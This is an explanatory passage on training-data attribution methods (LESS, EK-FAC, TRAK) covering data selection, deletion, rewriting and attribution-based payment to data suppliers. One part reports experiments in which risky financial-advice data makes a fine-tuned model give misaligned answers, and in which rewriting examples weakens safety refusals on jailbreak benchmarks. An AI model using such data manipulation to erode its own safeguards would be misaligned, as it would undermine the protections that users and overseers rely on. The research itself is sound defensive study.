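One task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, LESS scored 0.63. When the harmless data also included safe replies to unsafe requests, its score fell to 0.37, because these replies resembled the unsafe examples. The score of WildGuard, a purpose-built safety classifier, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82.

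In a test on facts, Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting texts, for example "Microsoft" with "Google", so that keyword matching would not find them easily. The keyword method BM25 then ranked about 31% of the supporting texts in its top 50, while the cosine similarity of gradients ranked 63% there. Much of the disagreement over keyword search arises because it does well when the right text shares rare words with the query and badly when the test removes them. Comparing the model's internal activations also found 63% of the supporting texts, so gradients had no clear advantage over a method with no causal interpretation.

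The third task was to select training data. For fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, LESS averaged 61.2 over three benchmarks, compared with 61.8 for random selection. A weighted comparison of activations averaged 63.0 and used about half as much compute as LESS. Three random selections ranged from 59.4 to 60.9 on one of the benchmarks, so gaps of about a point mean little. Xia and colleagues did report gains from LESS, so its success may depend on the model and the pool of data.

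### Choosing a test

A suitable test removes the same kind of data, and measures the same outcome, as the decision the scores are meant to support.

1. To explain an existing model, repeat its run with the same seed and data order. To predict the next one, average over several seeds, and use a pilot with two seeds per subset to measure the noise.
2. Remove units of the right size. Random halves are suitable for ranking large mixtures of data. To value websites, remove whole websites, and to value single texts, remove a random sample of single texts as well as the ones with the highest scores.
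3. If the decision depends on the sign or size of a score, plot predicted against measured effects and check the slope and offset. The LDS is enough only when the order of large subsets is all that matters.
4. If the goal is only to find texts that state a fact or contain an error, use examples with known labels, which requires no retraining for each method. Include texts that look similar but are irrelevant.
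5. Run the same test on random selection, BM25 and a comparison of activations. If one of these does as well as the gradient scores, the extra computation is hard to justify.

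## Selecting, removing and paying for data with uncertain scores

How accurate a score needs to be depends on the decision. A curator who picks thousands of texts can misjudge many of them and still end up with a better training set. An engineer who deletes texts to change a model's behaviour has to predict what the deletion will do, which is harder than finding relevant texts. Payment requires the most accuracy, because an error in a supplier's score changes what that supplier is paid, even if the scores work well on average.

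### Selecting training data

In the earlier example, the contributions vary only a tenth as much as the noise in the scores. If a curator keeps the top 1,000 of 10,000 texts, only about 57% of them are helpful. But if one unit is the standard deviation of contributions across texts, the selected texts contribute about 175 units in total, while a random 1,000 contribute zero on average, give or take 32. The ranking beats random selection almost every time, although it is nearly useless for judging any single text. This assumes that contributions add up and that the errors are independent.

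Errors that many texts share don't average out. Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, used LESS-style scores to choose 1,000 examples from a pool of 5,000 school-level word problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 5,000 general instructions. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on each selection and tested it on GSM8K:

| Selection | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest scores | 26.3% |
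| Random, with prompts of similar length to the highest-scoring ones | 32.3% |
| Random | 38.9% |
| Highest scores within each source and length range | 55.3% |

The 1,000 highest-scoring examples were all word problems, mostly with prompts of 30 to 66 tokens. The last method took equal numbers from both sources and from four length ranges within each. The pool already had these proportions, so a random selection roughly meets the same quotas. The gain of 16 points over random selection must therefore come mainly from ranking examples within groups. Using the same scores to compare examples across groups did harm.

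The size of the gain is uncertain, because accuracy changed by up to 8.9 points when Su and colleagues retrained on identical selections. Random selection reached 52.9% in one of the three repetitions, far above its average.

*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) also found that the selection rule matters. LESS normally ranks each candidate by its similarity to the closest query, which can fill the selection with examples that suit only a few queries. Choosing the best remaining candidate for each query in turn worked better for small selections. With this rule, gradient similarity gave the lowest query loss on all five target tasks and the best benchmark results on three. Its advantage shrank as the selections grew, and simpler similarity measures did as well or better with a different pool of candidates.

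A lower loss did not always mean better answers, either. Nayak and colleagues trained models on only the tenth of the pool closest to the queries. Measuring closeness with an off-the-shelf sentence encoder gave better results than using gradients on four of the five benchmarks, even though the query loss was much higher. Influence functions and TracIn estimate changes in loss, so even perfectly accurate estimates might not select the best data for a benchmark.

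### Counting the cost of selection

Scoring 200,000 candidates to choose 10,000 takes about as much compute as training on all 200,000 for one epoch, because each candidate needs a gradient, and LESS needs one at several checkpoints. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, fine-tuned over 600 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and counted the compute for both selection and training. Gradient-based selection was almost never the best use of a fixed compute budget. They estimate that it becomes worthwhile when the model being trained is about ten times as large as the scoring model, and they also recommend it when the same gradients can be reused for many tasks.

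Selecting data by comparing the model's internal activations takes less compute than LESS. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected 10,000 examples from 200,000 for each of seven tasks. The average scores were 42.2 for random selection balanced across sources, 44.2 for LESS, and 46.4 for a similarity measure based on activations. They did not run LESS on their full pool of 5.8 million examples because it required too much compute. At equal total compute, even the activation method beat random selection only when it selected about 326,000 examples or more.

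Researchers have also reduced the computation needed for gradient selection. Su and colleagues reused gradients from an earlier checkpoint and recomputed them only for the 30% of candidates that looked most promising. This recovered the same top 1,000 in every main setting and cut the time spent on gradients by a factor of about 3.5, but only from the second selection onward. In pretraining, a small model can do the scoring. *BLISS* (2025) includes the training of its small scoring models in its total compute and finds it negligible compared with pretraining itself.

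Selection can also help in reinforcement learning. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) reports 69.5% accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the most influential 10% of the data in each phase. Random selection on the same schedule gave 67.3%, and the full dataset gave 68.0%. These accuracies isolate the benefit of the ranking but do not account for the compute needed to produce it.

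Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that attribution should produce selection criteria that developers can reuse. A ranking of documents applies only to the run it was computed for. But if the scores suggest that some property of a text makes it useful, developers can test that property on a new corpus and build a filter for it that takes little compute. The filter would have to beat simpler ones at equal total compute, including the compute used to find the property.

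Matlin and colleagues also point out that a text's past contribution can be a poor guide to its future value. A model that has already learned a skill from one text may gain nothing more from it, while another text may become useful only after the model has learned something else. They report no new experiments, and they say their position would fail if criteria found through attribution did not beat perplexity filters or classifiers on new corpora. That standard is demanding but fair, and the fine-tuning comparisons above do not meet it because they choose examples from the same pools that they score.

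### Removing or rewriting the texts behind a behaviour

In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee tried to remove habits that a 7-billion-parameter model showed after fine-tuning, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked about 25,000 training examples with several methods, including EK-FAC and an LLM judge, then retrained the model without the top 10% or 25%. For most of the seven behaviours, this worked no better than deleting examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet deleting 10% of the data did not make the model use them less. The clear exception was refusing harmful requests, which targeted deletion reduced.

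One explanation is that the model had already learned to act as an assistant before fine-tuning, and almost any fine-tuning data brought out the whole set of habits. Training on coding problems alone brought out most of them. If this explanation is right, no small group of examples is responsible, and the remaining data can always make up for what was deleted.

Rosser and Lee also ran a test with a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave more generally, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then deleted half of the mixture:

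| Method | Share of the risky examples deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe trained on activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| LLM judge | 97% | 0% |

EK-FAC found slightly more of the risky examples than comparing activations did, but deleting the examples it selected left twice as many misaligned answers. Even when the responsible examples are known, the share a method finds does not determine the effect of deleting its selection.

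Deletion can also fail because it removes whole documents when individual tokens would be a better target. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to trace toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model. Dropping the highest-scoring 10% of documents cut toxicity by at most 10%, and dropping half cut it by 33% but made perplexity 21% worse. Many documents had scored highly because of common words or a few unusual tokens. Penalising about 2% of the tokens during pretraining, chosen by a more specific score, cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten.

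Another option is to keep the influential examples but rewrite their responses. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used EK-FAC to find fine-tuning examples that affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. For four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they deleted 2.5% of the data, doubled its weight, or rewrote its responses while keeping the instructions. Deleting and reweighting had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting consistently shifted the behaviour in both directions, and it worked better on influential examples than on random ones.

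They repeated the experiment with safety refusals in the largest model. The influential examples in this table are those that scored as most helpful for refusing, and higher numbers mean safer behaviour on two collections of harmful requests:

| Change | HarmBench, influential | HarmBench, random | WildJailbreak, influential | WildJailbreak, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
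| Delete | 0.825 | 0.806 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.853 | 0.779 | 0.793 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.844 | 0.880 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.631 | 0.334 | 0.346 |

Deleting the supposedly most helpful examples did less damage than deleting random ones. Rewriting had much larger effects, but in the last row, rewriting random examples worked almost as well on WildJailbreak, so much of the effect came from the new responses rather than the choice of examples. Encouraging refusal also worsened the score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals, from 0.516 to 0.252.

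Rewriting an example can help more than deleting it because rewriting replaces a harmful contribution with a helpful one. If an example's current response contributes −0.001 and a new response would contribute +0.010, deleting the example improves the query loss by 0.001, while rewriting it improves the loss by 0.011. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores, the new responses scored higher, and the harmful examples' scores changed sign. Their result shows that influence scores can locate examples worth changing, even though the original scores mostly did not predict the effect of deletion in these experiments.

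### The case for paying by attribution

Paying per token is simpler, but it rewards padding and pays the same for a careful proof as for a repetitive chat log of equal length. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the price should depend on how much the data improve the model. At present, sellers cannot prove that their data are worth a premium, and buyers cannot check. Attribution could also let authors earn more when the model draws on their work more often. Supporters of this approach include researchers, attribution companies, and the music rights organisations STIM in Sweden and SOCAN in Canada.

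But Xu and colleagues' pricing scheme shows how hard this is with current scores. In their small trial, influence scores were negatively correlated with measured usefulness in several domains. Their formula also rescales each measure so that the lowest source gets 0 and the highest gets 1. With only two sources, any difference between them becomes the largest possible difference. The formula bases its price ranges on how much three valuation methods disagree, which Xu and colleagues call a heuristic. A narrow range therefore doesn't rule out an error that all three methods share.

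Developers can also shift the scores. In *FU-AUTHOR*, a Dartmouth College study, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) trained an 11-million-parameter model on 20 popular out-of-copyright books. They treated 15 books as requiring payment to their authors and five as free to use. For each of 1,000 generated characters, the 1,000 highest-scoring training examples earned equal payments. The paid authors' original share of the payments was 72%, close to their 75% share of the books.

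The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the authors' books while training it to do worse on the free ones. Because badly predicted examples tend to have large gradients, the scores moved towards the free books. These are averages over five ways of dividing up the books:

| Post-training | Fall in authors' share, TRAK | Fall in authors' share, LoGra | Accuracy on authors' text |
|---|---|---|---|
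| None | – | – | 68.1% |
| Fine-tuning only | 9.1% | 6.9% | 60.5% |
| With weak unlearning of the free books | 35.8% | 15.3% | 58.0% |
| With stronger unlearning | 62.5% | 16.7% | 48.4% |

Keating and colleagues argue that the developer got more value from the books' authors while paying them less. As evidence of more value, they report that an LLM judge recognised the source book in 82% of the generated texts after the strongest treatment, up from 67%. But the model also became much worse at predicting unseen text from the same books, so an overall gain in value is doubtful. The model and corpus are tiny, and the researchers do not claim that every attribution-based scheme would fail this way.

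Defenders of such schemes can reply that the choice of method matters, since the authors lost far less under LoGra than under TRAK. An auditor could also compute the scores at a checkpoint saved before post-training, though these scores would miss anything the model learned from the authors afterwards. A contract could forbid unlearning the free books, but it could hardly forbid fine-tuning on licensed text, which reduced the payments by itself. The strongest reply is probably to measure the effect of leaving a whole source out of training, because the result does not depend on the size of any gradient. This takes many training runs and would probably be practical only on small models, whose results might not carry over to the large one.

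### Two suppliers with overlapping scores

Suppose a developer pays news agencies A and B $2,000 for every 0.001 by which each agency's articles lower the loss on a set of queries. The estimated contributions are 0.030 for A (95% interval 0.010 to 0.050) and 0.020 for B (95% interval 0.000 to 0.040).

Paying agencies A and B in proportion to their point scores gives A $60,000 and B $40,000. If the errors are independent, the difference of 0.010 between the scores has a 95% interval of −0.018 to 0.038. Two agencies with identical true contributions would show a gap at least this large about half the time. If a new set of training runs gave scores of 0.022 for A and 0.028 for B, A's payment would fall to $44,000 even though its articles had not changed.

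A no-difference band avoids such swings by splitting the total equally unless the interval for the difference excludes zero. Both agencies then get $50,000 in either case. The test should use the interval for the difference because the intervals for the two scores can overlap even when the difference is significant. With these error sizes, the two scores' intervals overlap until the scores are 0.040 apart, but a gap of 0.029 is significant.

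The band makes payments jump at its edge. If the scores total 0.050, a gap of 0.028 still gives each agency $50,000, while a gap of 0.029 gives them $79,000 and $21,000. Shrinking the gap instead avoids this jump. If the developer keeps 30% of the original gap, A gets $53,000 and B $47,000. Equal payments per supplier would also reward an agency for splitting itself in two, so a real contract should probably set equal prices per token or article.

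None of these rules accounts for overlap between the agencies, which often cover the same events. Suppose that the query loss is 1.000 with both agencies, 1.030 without A, 1.020 without B and 1.080 without either. Together they contribute 0.080, much more than the sum of their separate effects. The developer could pay for the joint effect and let the agencies divide the money by a rule agreed in advance, such as the number of articles (here 45% from A and 55% from B). The Shapley value also divides the joint effect, but it depends on the uncertain scores:

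| Rule | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects, point scores | $60,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Separate effects, no-difference band | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Joint effect, split by articles | $72,000 | $88,000 | $160,000 |
| Joint effect, Shapley value | $90,000 | $70,000 | $160,000 |

Paying suppliers as a group makes the total more reliable, but the split no longer reflects which agency's articles were more useful. Suppliers may accept this if a large part of their income would otherwise depend on noise. A developer who pays 1,000 suppliers about $50,000 each, with independent errors of about $10,000 per payment, will misjudge the total bill by less than 1%, even though each supplier's payment is off by about 20%.

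### When to value whole sources

The gap between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is an interaction. For a group $S$, with higher-order terms left out,

$$c(S,q) \approx \sum_{i \in S} c_i + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}, \qquad c_{ij} = c(\{i,j\},q) - c_i - c_j$$

For the two agencies, the interaction is 0.080 − 0.030 − 0.020 = 0.030. An interaction is positive when sources can replace each other and negative when the model needs both. Adding up scores leaves out the interactions, whose sum can be larger than the sum of the scores because a group contains so many pairs. For example, 1,000 documents form 499,500 pairs. If each document contributes 0.00001 and each pair adds an interaction of 0.0000001, the documents contribute 0.01 to the group's effect and the interactions about 0.05.

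Valuing a whole source makes sense when a contract or deletion will cover all of it. Group effects are also easier to distinguish from training noise than the effects of single examples. With 20 suppliers, leaving out one at a time requires 21 versions of the training set, including the full set. Training on each version with eight seeds takes 168 runs, which is feasible for a small model. Measuring interactions between sources requires more runs that leave out several at once, starting with the sources that overlap most.

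However, documents with opposite effects can cancel out in a source's total. If a website contains both good explanations and harmful spam, its average value might be close to zero, and the best choice would be to keep only part of it. The developer can use scores for single documents as a guide to dividing the site, then measure the effect of each part by retraining.
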